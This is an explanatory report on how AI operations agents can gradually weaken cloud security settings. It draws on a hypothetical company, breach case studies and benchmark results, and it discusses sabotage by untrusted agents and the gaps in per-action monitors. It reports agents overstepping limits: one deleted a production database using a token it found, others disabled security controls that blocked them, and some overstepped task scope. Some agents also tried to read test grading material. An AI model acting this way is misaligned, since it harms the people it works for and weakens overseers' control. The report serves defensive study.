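# Gradual weakening of security settings by AI agents: how it accumulates and how it can be caught

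## Agents that change security settings, and what counts as low stakes

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software on their own, and many companies now use them to help run live computer systems. These agents change some of the settings that keep attackers out. An agent can gradually weaken a system's defences, by mistake or on purpose, through many changes that each look reasonable.

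A hypothetical company sells bicycle parts online, rents its servers from a cloud provider and has no security staff. In June it gives an operations agent administrator access to its cloud account, and the agent makes sixty changes that month. It restarts servers, adds disk space, renews certificates and repairs failed jobs. Four of these changes also make the company easier to attack.

| Day | Problem | What the agent does | Side effect |
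|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A warehouse contractor cannot reach the stock database | Widens the firewall range from one address to 65,536 | Strangers' computers can now try to log in to the database |
| 11 | A patch job restarts the web server during a sale | Pauses the patch job | Known flaws stay open until someone resumes the job |
| 19 | The nightly sales report fails for lack of access | Lets the report program read all stored files instead of one folder | Whoever takes over the report program can read customer records |
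| 27 | The storage bill exceeds its budget | Cuts log retention from a year to 30 days | Evidence of an older break-in disappears |

Each of the four changes solved the problem at hand. An engineer who looked at any one of them would probably have approved it, perhaps with reservations about the firewall, but nobody at the company has looked at all four together.

### The settings, and how an agent changes them

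A firewall rule describes network traffic that the firewall lets through. A typical rule gives a range of source addresses and a port, the number that identifies one service on a machine. The contractor's address had changed, so the old rule no longer matched it. The agent allowed the whole block of addresses around the new one, when it could have entered only the new one, so that the next change would not cause another failure. Nearly all the addresses in that block belong to people with no connection to the contractor.

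An identity is an account under which a person or program acts, and its permissions are the things it may do. Microsoft's advice on connecting agents to other clouds uses one setting to determine which identity can log in and another to determine what that identity can reach. The sales report program in the example has its own identity, as most automated programs do. In a survey by the security training institute SANS, 76% of organizations reported sharp growth in such identities, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). The usual rule for permissions is least privilege, which means that each account gets only the permissions its work requires. The report program now violates that rule, because it needed access to one folder and has access to all of them.

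A patch is a software maker's correction for a flaw. Attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was, so an unpatched server becomes riskier to run as the weeks pass. A log is a running record of events, such as who logged in and which settings they changed, and the retention period is how long the company keeps it.

Administrators can change all of these by hand in a web console or by typing commands. Larger organizations mostly prefer infrastructure as code, in which tools build servers, networks and permissions from files that describe them. The files hold the declared state, and the configuration actually running is the live state. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a tool compares the declared state with the state it has on record, plans the steps between them, and sends the matching requests to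 the cloud provider. Consoles and commands send the same kind of request. An agent with privileged access, meaning permission to change settings as well as read them, can therefore change the live system either by editing the files or by going straight to the provider.

Li and colleagues focus mainly on agents that get in each other's way, but they also observe that each person or agent has only a partial view of the account, which matters for security too. The provider receives every request but not the reason for it. In the bicycle company's account, the provider has a complete list of June's changes but doesn't know that the patch job was supposed to resume after the sale.

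### What operations agents do in 2026

Much of these agents' work is diagnosis. In an example from Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, an alert arrives at 3:47 a.m. because a production server is running short of memory. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping services running) acknowledges the alert and finds that memory use has climbed for two hours and reached 94%. It checks that nobody has recently released new code, recalls that a restart fixed the same problem before, and proposes another restart.

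The power to act on a diagnosis is newer, at least in the big providers' own products. Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a comparable product, DevOps Agent, in March 2026. AWS (2026) advertised it as a teammate that resolves and prevents incidents, both in Amazon's cloud and outside it. Earlier AWS guidance told customers to give the agent read-only permissions, but from 25 August 2026 they could let it create and modify resources, according to AWS's *What's new*. The feature is off by default, and the audit log ties every action to the person who approved it. By December the product, renamed AWS Ops Agent, could carry out a repair plan one stage at a time and roll changes back, according to AWS's *Document history*.

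Several layers of permission determine what such an agent can do. The ready-made policy for the Amazon agent, AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), allows every action in the account except those of nine services, which mostly handle identities, credentials and account administration. It covers changes to firewall rules, patch jobs and log retention, but not the extra permission from day 19.

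The policy sets an upper limit on what the agent can do, but Amazon also restricts the agent to a list of supported actions. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested the feature three days after its release. Takayama first deleted a firewall rule in front of a database, and the agent correctly proposed to restore it. The repair failed because opening a firewall rule was not on Amazon's list, even though the policy allowed it. In a second test, with a broken network route, the agent asked for approval and added the route once Takayama approved. For each approved action, the agent receives temporary credentials that cover only that operation. It refuses some operations, including deletions, even if the operator approves them.

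Those are fairly tight limits, and the bicycle company has none of them, because it connected its own agent with an administrator's role. It is hard to say how many real companies resemble it. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In the survey, 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and roughly three in ten would let an agent change a production environment without anyone checking its work. While 84% said they could see how their AI systems access data and systems, only 49% said they could audit every action an agent takes. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the issue, told Zorz that organizations put off restricting an agent until they understand it better, and that they rarely reach that point.

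### Untrusted agents, sabotage and monitors

An untrusted agent is an AI agent whose operator cannot assume it has good intentions, though it may have them. Sabotage is deliberate harm to a system by an agent that appears to be doing its assigned work. Anthropic's sabotage risk report for its Claude Opus 4.6 model uses a similar definition, in which a model with powerful access inside an organization autonomously uses that access to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organization's systems or decisions.

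Anthropic, for one, has become less sure that it can rule this out. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low, where it had previously said very low, citing uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. This falls well short of evidence that operations agents sabotage their employers, but it does mean that a company buying an agent can't assume the developer has ruled out the possibility.

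A weakening change is any change that makes a system easier to attack, whatever the motive. All four changes in the table qualify, and together they lower the company's security posture, the overall strength of its defences at a given moment. If the company never wanted its database open to 65,536 addresses, the new rule is also a misconfiguration, a setting that leaves a system less secure than its owner intends. The table doesn't show whether any of the four changes is sabotage.

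The most common safeguard is a per-action monitor, a person or program that judges each change without adding it to earlier ones. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes an example for its Azure agent. In review mode, the agent states the problem, its proposed action and the likely downtime, and an administrator presses "Approve" or "Deny". In autonomous mode, the agent acts at once and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents and security alerts. The agent-wide default is review mode, but new incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to autonomous mode.

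Microsoft also advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then let it act autonomously on the kinds they consistently approve. That is sensible for restarts, but for firewall repairs it would turn a few weeks of individually reasonable approvals into a standing permission. There is also commercial pressure to give agents more autonomy. In December 2026, Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, said that many companies still have people approve agents' actions one at a time, which limits the technology's usefulness (Inside IT, *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*).

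### The meaning of low-stakes

The term "low-stakes" comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In 2021 he defined a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The definition assumes that people can notice and correct errors before anything irreversible happens. A system that could quickly corrupt its own training, or seize resources from its owners, would violate that assumption.

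To state this formally, suppose the system makes T successive decisions. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the expected outcome if every later decision is good. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before feedback on one decision can change the system's behaviour. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision then shrinks towards zero as T grows. The bound is only useful if ρk, roughly the damage the system can do before anyone corrects it, is small compared with what is at stake.

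Christiano had retraining in mind. For a company that buys its agent ready-made, the nearest equivalent of k is the number of changes the agent makes before someone notices and reverses a given one. At sixty changes a month, k is about 14 with weekly checks and about 180 with quarterly checks.

Gradual weakening is usually classed as low stakes because each change seems to do little harm by itself and to be easy to reverse. An agent that deletes the only copy of the customer database does all its damage in one step, and no later check helps. If an agent widens a firewall range instead, an attacker still has to find the database and get past its password. The new setting also stays visible to anyone with access, and one command reverses it. This is consistent with Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed millions of interactions and found that 0.8% of agent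 actions appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the activity was software engineering, however, so the figure is a loose guide to cloud operations. A reversible action can also have irreversible consequences. The company can narrow its firewall range in a minute, but doing so won't undo the copying of customer records that has already happened.

Security settings fit the definition less well than this suggests. Some single settings can expose a whole company, which makes ρ large from the start. Assuming that later decisions are good also hides much of the harm. Pausing the patch job on day 11 does almost no harm if a careful administrator resumes it on day 12. The formal accounting therefore assigns most of the loss to each later day when the agent leaves the job off, and on those days there is no change for a per-action monitor to judge.

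The day 27 change poses a different problem because it affects k. It shortens log retention, which destroys evidence needed for correction. Christiano's assumption excludes systems that can quickly corrupt the process that corrects them, but an agent with administrator access to the logs may be able to corrupt that process slowly.

Christiano argued that AI systems could do enormous harm even in a low-stakes setting. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, and thought the danger would remain if people could not understand the pieces. The bicycle company is a small version of that world. Whether its situation in June was low-stakes depends on how quickly the four changes add up to a way in for an attacker, and on whether any check finds them before an attacker does. The company would also have to decide what to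 do with the agent afterwards. An honest agent in a hurry could have made the same four changes as one that intended harm, and the company might not be able to tell from its records which kind it had.

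## How one wrong setting can cause a major breach

Christiano defines a situation as low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. A security setting fits that definition if the harm from any one change is bounded, someone finds and fixes a bad change before an attacker exploits it, and the fix restores whatever the company lost. At least one of these conditions failed in each of four incidents between 2019 and 2026.

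### Four incidents

Capital One, an American bank, kept credit card applications on servers rented from Amazon. Traffic to those servers passed through a web application firewall, a program that filters requests to a website. A source with direct knowledge of the investigation told Krebs on Security (2019) that a mistake in the firewall's configuration let an outsider relay requests through it to an internal Amazon service. That service issues temporary credentials, and the firewall's credentials gave permission to list and read every file in the bank's storage folders.

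Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, had built a scanner to look for Amazon customers with this kind of mistake. She copied the bank's data on 22 and 23 March 2019. The bank learned of the flaw from an outside researcher on 17 July. Capital One (2019) estimated that the theft affected 106 million people in the United States and Canada. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Paige A. Thompson* (2021), prosecutors dated the unauthorized access from 12 March, so the flaw was open for at least 18 weeks. They also charged Thompson with stealing data from more than 30 organizations in all.

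The bank fixed the firewall at once, but the costs continued for years. Its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined it $80 million for moving to the cloud without an effective way to assess the risks and for correcting the problems too slowly (OCC, 2020). Customers' lawsuits cost another $190 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*. The government believes it has recovered the data and has seen no evidence of fraud. In January 2021, eighteen months after the breach came to light, Capital One discovered that Thompson had taken the Social Security numbers of about 4,700 more people.

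In the second incident, in July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft published some image recognition models with a download link that contained a token, a string of characters that works like a key to stored files. The token should have allowed people only to read the models. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that it instead gave full control, including the power to delete and overwrite files, over a storage account with 38 terabytes of private data. This data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages.

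The token was due to expire on 5 October 2021. The next day somebody extended it to 2051, presumably to get the download working again. Wiz, a cloud security company, found it in June 2023, and Microsoft revoked it two days after Wiz reported it. Microsoft's scanner had already detected the link, but the company had wrongly marked the finding as a false positive. Microsoft (2023) concluded that the link had exposed no customer data, and neither company reported a theft.

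Microsoft (2024) found that Russian state hackers had guessed the password of an old test account. The password was enough to log in because the account did not have multi-factor login, which requires users to prove their identity in a second way. From there, the hackers reached an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems, and used it to read employees' email. Microsoft said that its current rules would force multi-factor login on any such account created today. That rule seems to have been introduced after the old account was created and never applied to it.

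According to Microsoft (2024), the attack began in late November 2023 and the company discovered it on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks later. The damage continued after Microsoft shut the intruders out, because some of the stolen emails contained passwords and other secrets. By March the hackers had used these to enter some of Microsoft's source code repositories and internal systems (Microsoft, 2024). They had also taken correspondence between Microsoft and US government agencies. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, ordered the affected agencies in *ED 24-02* to search that correspondence and reset any compromised credentials.

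The most recent case is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Its founder said that AI had written all the code. The site used a database service, Supabase, whose customers can safely publish their database key if they also set rules for which rows a visitor may see. Moltbook had no such rules. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the company's researchers found the key within minutes by browsing the site like normal users. Anyone with the key could edit any post and read login tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private conversations, some of which contained users' keys for other companies' services. Moltbook fixed the last flaw about three hours after Wiz first made contact. Another researcher had found the same mistake independently.

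| Incident | Time open | Was the harm bounded? | Did discovery come before exploitation? | Did repair restore the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One | At least 18 weeks | No, the firewall could read every storage folder | No | No, the data had left the bank |
| Storage token | Almost three years | No, the token controlled the whole account | Apparently | Apparently there was no loss |
| Test account | Unknown; intruders inside for about seven weeks | No, the account led to corporate email | No | No, stolen secrets opened other systems |
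| Moltbook | A few days | No, the key opened the whole database | Apparently | In part; users can replace tokens, but not the privacy of their messages |

In all four cases, the wrong setting gave access to far more than its purpose required. The damage depended largely on who found the mistake first. Microsoft and Moltbook had no control over that, and an attacker could easily have found their mistakes before Wiz did.

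### How quickly attackers arrive

Security researchers measure attackers' speed by leaving decoy credentials or weakly protected servers where attackers are likely to look, then recording how long it takes until someone uses them. In Orca Security's *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report*, attackers used an Amazon access key left on GitHub, a site for sharing code, after two minutes and reached a decoy web server after three minutes. They opened public storage folders after an hour and used the keys inside within eight hours. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) describes a similar test by Clutch Security, in which attackers took a few minutes to use keys left on GitHub and several hours to use those on PyPI, a library of Python software.

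The newest measurements, from May 2026, show how quickly attackers act once they find a way in. In CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026), attackers took Amazon keys from decoy AI servers and tested most of them against Amazon's systems in under 90 seconds. The study was small, covering five days and six attacking operations. On a decoy described by the SANS Internet Storm Center, an intruder logged in with a weak password and had set up lasting access 22 seconds later. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* describes a November 2025 attack on a real company, in which the attacker found test credentials in a public storage folder and had full administrator access eight minutes later.

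Periodic review is far too slow to catch such a mistake before an attacker does. If a mistake is equally likely at any moment between two reviews, a weekly review finds it after three and a half days on average, and a quarterly review after about six and a half weeks. The chance that a review finds it first is the time an attacker takes divided by the interval between reviews. For the keys in Orca's storage folders, where attackers took eight hours, that chance is 1 in 21 with weekly review and 1 in 273 with quarterly review. For a key on GitHub, where they took two minutes, it is about 1 in 5,000 with weekly review and 1 in 65,000 with quarterly review. The bicycle company's agent makes a change roughly every twelve hours, so attackers would probably have used such a key before the agent made its next change.

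Automated checks can keep up with attackers. In a 2023 test by the security company Palo Alto Networks, attackers picked up Amazon keys from GitHub in under five minutes, but GitHub's scanner detected an exposed key within two minutes, and Amazon automatically quarantined the keys (IT Brew, 2023).

Experiments with decoys probably overstate the danger of an ordinary wrong setting, because researchers put decoys exactly where attackers search. Microsoft's token was on GitHub for almost three years without a reported theft. The bicycle company's database accepts connections from only 65,536 addresses, so most scanners can't reach it. The report program's extra permission is invisible from outside. A weekly review has a reasonable chance of catching changes like these before an attacker does, though the company can't know how much time it has.

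### One large loss and hundreds of small ones

Judging an agent by its average mistake can hide the risk. Suppose that a company's agents make 500 weakening changes in a year. For 499 of them, the only cost is $100 of an engineer's time to correct the setting. The remaining change exposes the customer database. There is a 5% chance that attackers find it before the company does, and the loss would then be $4 million. The expected loss for the year is:

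499 × $100 + 0.05 × $4,000,000 = $49,900 + $200,000 = $249,900

One change out of 500 accounts for 80% of the total. The numbers are invented but not exaggerated. Capital One's fine and settlement came to $270 million, the cost of 2.7 million of the $100 corrections.

The company would have trouble learning this from experience. In 19 years out of 20, attackers don't arrive in time to exploit a wrong setting, and the company loses about $50,000 to agent mistakes that cost $100 each. A manager who relied on that record might try to halve the number of minor mistakes, which would save about $25,000 a year. Cutting the chance of the large loss from 5% to 1% would save an average of $160,000 a year.

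The same problem affects Christiano's formula, where ρ stands for the harm from the worst single decision. If attackers act before a good later decision can stop them, ρ is $200,000, not $100. With a correction delay k of 14 (the bicycle company's figure for weekly checks), ρk rises from $1,400 to $2.8 million. The formula uses the worst case instead of the average because an untrusted agent might choose to make fourteen of the worst possible changes in a row, which an honest agent would be very unlikely to do.

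### Making a dangerous action reversible

A company can sometimes reduce the harm its agent's mistakes can cause without making the agent more careful. PocketOS is a small company that sells booking management software to car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing routine work in the company's test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

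The agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, which it assumed belonged only to the test environment. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it worked for everything in the account. The agent used one API call, a command that one program sends to another, to delete the live database and the backups stored with it. This took nine seconds. The best backup Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, customers came to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

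Railway, the company that hosted the database, later recovered the data. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained that customers who deleted a volume through the website had always had 48 hours to undo it, and that only the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since given API users the same 48 hours, and it now delays deleting backups too. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token's permissions, but Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed, though the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious.

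An agent can still make the same mistake and send the same command, but the customer can now undo it if someone notices within two days. That is likely with a missing database, and Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes. Two days is a short time for a small company, though, because a volume deleted on a Friday afternoon, as this one was, would be permanently lost by Sunday afternoon. Replit (2025), which runs a service for building software with AI, keeps deleted databases for seven days.

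Other designs limit the harm. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for files that outsiders may download, so that a bad link exposes nothing else. Microsoft advises customers to set links like the researchers' to expire within an hour, although this offers little protection if someone can extend the expiry date by thirty years. Capital One had replaced most Social Security numbers in its files with generated substitutes and kept the means of recovering the originals elsewhere. More than 99% of the Social Security numbers stayed safe, even though the intruder could decrypt the files.

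Data theft is harder to undo than deletion. A grace period lets operators restore a deleted database, but it doesn't help if a firewall rule exposes that database and someone copies the data.

### The case for keeping the label

Most weakening changes do no harm unless something else goes wrong. Thompson needed the firewall to have excessive permissions as well as a misconfiguration, and the hackers who breached Microsoft needed an old application with too much access. The four incidents are also a biased sample, because companies rarely report a setting that was wrong for a month and then got fixed. They show that one setting can lead to an enormous loss, but not how often it does. In practice, if the bicycle company treated all sixty of June's changes as high-stakes, whoever approved them would probably soon stop reading them closely.

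An engineer who approves a slightly loose firewall rule is relying on the permissions behind it, usually without checking them, and those permissions may already be wrong. Attackers also look for specific weaknesses. Thompson searched Amazon's customers for one particular mistake, so a company that had made it was much more likely to be breached than the average company. An untrusted agent that can see the whole account could be just as selective.

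The label therefore fits most weakening changes, but the rest account for most of the expected loss. A company would be safer applying it to a particular change in its own systems than to a whole category, such as firewall rules or permissions. The label would fit opening a port on a test server that holds no data and can't connect to other systems. It would not fit the bicycle company's change to its log retention, because nobody can recover the eleven months of deleted logs. It also would not fit the permission from day 19, which let the report program read every stored file, as Capital One's firewall could.

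## How often AI agents weaken security without meaning to

In the invented example of the bicycle company, four of the sixty changes the agent made in June weakened security. If the agent meant well, its honest error rate (the share of a well-meaning agent's changes that weaken security) was about 7%. A real company would need a real figure to estimate how quickly weak settings build up and to judge whether an agent's record is bad enough to look suspicious.

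Researchers have mostly measured proxies for this rate, such as insecure commands per task, scanner warnings per file, or the share of test runs in which an agent did more than its user wanted. Their results range from 0.16% to 93%, mostly because they counted different things.

### Insecure steps and insecure tasks

Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman (2025) made the closest measurement, in *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt*. They gave OpenHands, an open-source agent, 93 software setup tasks, such as installing a program's dependencies or configuring a database. They ran the tasks with five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and gave the agent no security instructions beyond its defaults. The agent took 12,462 steps in 455 runs, and a language model used as a detector flagged 228 of those steps (1.8%) as insecure. But 94 runs (21%) contained at least one flagged step. The share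 of runs with a flagged step ranged from 16% with GPT-4o to 27% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

More than half of the insecure steps exposed sensitive information, for example by writing a database password into a script. The next most common mistake was granting too much access, such as giving every user of a machine full control over a file. The bicycle company's agent made the same kind of mistake on day 19. In other cases, an agent ran a script from the internet without checking it or turned off a protection that was in its way.

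Kozak and colleagues labelled 500 steps by hand and found 18 insecure ones. The detector caught 11 of them and raised no false alarms, so its precision was 100% and its recall 61%. If it missed the same proportion everywhere, the true rate of insecure steps would be about 3%. With only 18 examples, though, sampling error alone would allow anything from about 2.3% to 4.7%. The researchers also tuned the detector on the same 500 steps, so it may do worse on new ones. Most of the misses were arguable cases, in which the agent did something reasonable in a test environment but unacceptable in production.

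Insecure steps came in clusters, with an average of 2.4 in each run that had any. Runs averaged 27 steps, so if each step had an independent 1.8% chance of being insecure, roughly 40% of runs would have had at least one. The actual share was about half that. A company that finds one bad setting should therefore check the agent's other steps on the same task.

Runs with insecure steps were also less likely to succeed. With GPT-4.1, the agent completed 55% of the tasks on which it took no insecure steps and 31% of the rest. Agents may take shortcuts when they are struggling, but hard tasks may also offer more chances to do something insecure.

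Kozak and colleagues then tested three ways to correct the behaviour. When they told the agent why a step was insecure, it chose a secure alternative 70% of the time on average. General reminders worked about 65% of the time. Across the three methods, GPT-4.1 corrected itself in 97% of cases, while Claude 4 Sonnet did so in 52%, even though it completed the most tasks.

All five models are now out of date. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang et al., 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5. It gave 18 combinations of agent software and model full administrator rights on running systems, with three attempts at each of 12 infrastructure jobs, mostly repairs. A language model then screened the 16,511 logged commands and flagged 27 (0.16%) as risky. Of those, 22 tried to inspect the test's grading material, three destroyed files, and only two weakened a defence. In both of those cases,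 an agent installing a storage system on seven machines had trouble with one profile in AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits what each program may do, and switched off AppArmor broadly.

Gao and colleagues used different tasks and definitions from Kozak and colleagues, so comparing their results does not show that agents have become ten times safer since 2025. Gao and colleagues also warn that their count is not a calibrated risk rate. Some logs were missing, and commands that were not flagged may not have been reviewed.

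The checks on the state of each system after the agent had finished are more informative. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the repair worked and 80.9% of those on whether it would last, for instance through a restart, but only 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up. On one task they almost always restored the service but left the incident marked as open, and on another they often left behind old packages or incorrect limits in a scheduler. Only these two tasks included cleanup checks, so the percentage is weak evidence about operations work in general. Still, all 18 combinations left something undone. The leftovers were mostly not security settings, but the same habit caused the trouble on day 11, when the bicycle company's agent paused a patch job to fix the website and never resumed it.

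### Comparison with human engineers

An error rate of 3% may be better or worse than that of the person who would otherwise do the work. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, compared language models with people on infrastructure as code. Nine models, in twelve configurations, wrote 1,196 files for 100 deployment scenarios. Shaw ran three security scanners on these and on 634 files written by people, then divided the number of warnings by the number of resources (such as servers and storage folders) that each file declared.

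Small files have more warnings per resource than large ones, whether a person or a model wrote them. Human-written files with a single resource had 4.5 warnings per resource, while those with twenty or more had 1.1. Shaw therefore compared files of similar size and found that the models' files had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many warnings per resource as the human-written ones. Among warnings that fit a standard category, the most common concerned networking, followed by identity and access, logging, and encryption. These are largely the settings that operations agents change.

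The gap was widest for the smallest files, at 4.9 times for files with a single resource. For files with twenty or more resources it was 1.4 times, and that gap could have been due to chance. This is a concern for a company whose agent makes many small changes, though Shaw tested complete new files, not edits to existing ones.

The main problem with this result is that 52 of Shaw's 100 prompts asked the models for something insecure, such as a server with a public address and an open port for remote login. The scanners count the open port as a flaw even when the model was told to include it. The people who wrote the human files were working on other jobs and had no such instructions, so for these prompts the comparison partly measures whether the models did what they were asked.

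Another 33 prompts asked for something protective, such as a private storage folder. The remaining 15 described a function and left security to the model, so only they can show what models do by default. On these prompts, the models' code had 4.0 times the density of warnings found in human code. Lokesh Chauhan, an outside researcher who audited the data, sorted the prompts by slightly different rules and got a ratio of 2.5. Chauhan had also noticed that the first version of the paper wrongly described all the prompts as purely functional, and Shaw corrected it.

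The insecure prompts don't explain the whole gap, since every configuration still had at least 2.4 times the human density without them, under either classification. The models probably wrote less secure files than the people in the sample, but how much their defaults differ is uncertain. The human sample is also a weak basis for comparison because it came from three public repositories and includes many polished examples that may never have run a real service. A scanner warning means that a file breaks a rule, not necessarily that an attacker could get in.

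Shaw's project also had three cloud security practitioners rate a sample of the scenarios. They agreed on whether a scenario posed a meaningful security decision barely more often than chance would predict. Any estimate of how often agents make unintentional errors depends on someone's judgement of what counts as an error, and experts may differ widely on that.

For software in general, agents may do better than people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) analyzed 37,623 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five commercial agents and a matched human baseline. The odds of a security smell, a pattern that often indicates a weakness, were 37% lower in agents' code than in human code, mainly because agents less often wrote passwords and other credentials directly into the code.

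This doesn't necessarily contradict Shaw. Kraishan looked at all kinds of code in real projects, where people choose the tasks and often correct the agent, while Shaw's models wrote infrastructure files in one attempt without help. Shaw's subject matter is closer to firewall rules and permissions, though Kraishan's conditions are more realistic.

Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, used the same public collection of pull requests but looked only at high-risk files, such as infrastructure code, build settings and shell scripts. They found at least one security smell in 38.9% of 4,022 pull requests by agents. Because they selected risky files, the figure does not apply to agents' pull requests in general, and the study gives no comparable figure for human pull requests. They used two language models as judges. On a hand-checked sample, about 91% of the judges' flags were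 correct, and the judges found about 78% of the real smells.

Most of the smells were fairly mild. About 82% concerned the software supply chain, typically an instruction to install a package without specifying its exact version, so a later installation may fetch different code. About 10% were excessive permissions, and 2% were overly open network settings.

The most serious findings were credentials in the code. Sakib and colleagues identified 74 genuine ones, of which people had introduced 50 (67.6%) and agents 24. A company therefore can't assume that every weakness in an agent's pull request is the agent's error. We can't tell who was more careful, though, without knowing how much of the code each had written. Reviewers and automated security tools missed 60 of the 74 (81.1%) before the code was merged.

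### Vague instructions and unsafe requests

An agent's error rate also depends on what people ask it to do and how clearly they ask. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark UnderSpecBench for their paper *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. It covers 69 kinds of operations task, such as rolling back a release or silencing an alert, each based on a real incident, a known software flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. They worded each task in 32 ways, from precise to very vague, and gave the resulting 2,208 prompts to five combinations of agent and model. The agents could act without anyone's approval. The researchers compared the system before and after to see whether the agent had crossed a boundary, by changing the wrong thing or doing more than the task required.

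Agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, and in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. In many runs, the agent asked a question or stopped without changing anything. The paper's abstract gives the higher range simply for "runs", but that range excludes these runs.

| Agent software and model | Asked the user | Acted | Crossed a boundary, share of all runs | Crossed a boundary, share of runs with action |
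|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 48% | 28% | 58% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 11% | 58% | 32% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 32% | 48% | 33% | 68% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 2% | 83% | 46% | 56% |

The agent running DeepSeek-v4 has the worst figure in the fourth column mainly because it hardly ever asked. When it acted, it was about as likely to overstep as most of the other agents. How often an agent asks also depends on the software around the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex as in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex makes asking easier.

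Agents acted unsafely most often when the prompt did not identify what they should change. When it named the exact object, 68% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe, compared with 9% when the wording was vaguest. Agents tended to pick a plausible candidate instead of asking which one the user meant. Even when the prompt named the exact object, they did more than necessary in 31% of the runs in which they acted.

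The amount of possible damage, by contrast, barely affected how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the prompt described a contained, low-impact setting and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. A company that wants its agent to be more careful with high-stakes changes can't assume that the agent will identify them.

Agents did worst on tasks involving infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, exceeding the proper scope in 77% of runs. One of these tasks was to shorten how long a debug log is kept, which resembles the bicycle company's change on day 27. Services often share settings of this kind, so an edit meant for one service can affect others. Ji and colleagues treat the 77% figure only as a trend because the group contains few tasks.

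These results don't give a reliable error rate for ordinary work. Ji and colleagues deliberately made most of their prompts vague and mostly used small or inexpensive models. Many of the boundaries also had nothing to do with security. For example, deleting the wrong code branch is a mistake, but it doesn't make the system easier to attack.

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 157 scenarios set in office workspaces, 22 of them harmless controls. In the others, a simulated user typically starts with ordinary requests and later asks for an unsafe change to a file. In one scenario, a release policy requires a person to approve new software before it goes live, and the unsafe change removes that requirement.

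Bisconti and colleagues scored the final file and ignored what the agent said about it, since an agent can give a reassuring answer and still write an unsafe setting. Across nine models, the file was unsafe in 44.4% of 1,403 scored cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest, 92.9%. Unclear cases counted as safe, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. However, each model went through each scenario only once, and some of the unsafe files, such as false training records, had little to do with a system's defences.

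These percentages measure how often the agent made a file unsafe when a user asked it to. The benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would have done so unprompted, or how often real users make such requests. The results are still relevant to honest mistakes, because hurried people do ask for bad changes. At the bicycle company, a manager might well have told the agent to stop the patch job during the sale.

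Unsafe requests succeeded more often after a few harmless ones than at the start of a conversation. This is only weak evidence that a gradual approach makes agents less careful, because the scenarios also differed in other ways.

An agent can also weaken a defence that nobody asked it to touch. *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (Irregular, 2026) describes experiments in which agents did routine jobs in a simulated company. Their standing instructions encouraged them to get the job done and did not mention security. When a security control blocked their work, some agents disabled it or found a way around it. Irregular, which sells AI security services, reports that this happened in "a meaningful fraction of runs". Its summary gives no run counts, so the experiments show that this can happen but not how often.

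They are also harder to describe as "honest". An agent that leaves a firewall range too wide may not have noticed the risk, but one that turns off security software has removed something whose purpose is obvious, though it may still have been trying only to finish its task.

### From short tests to months of changes

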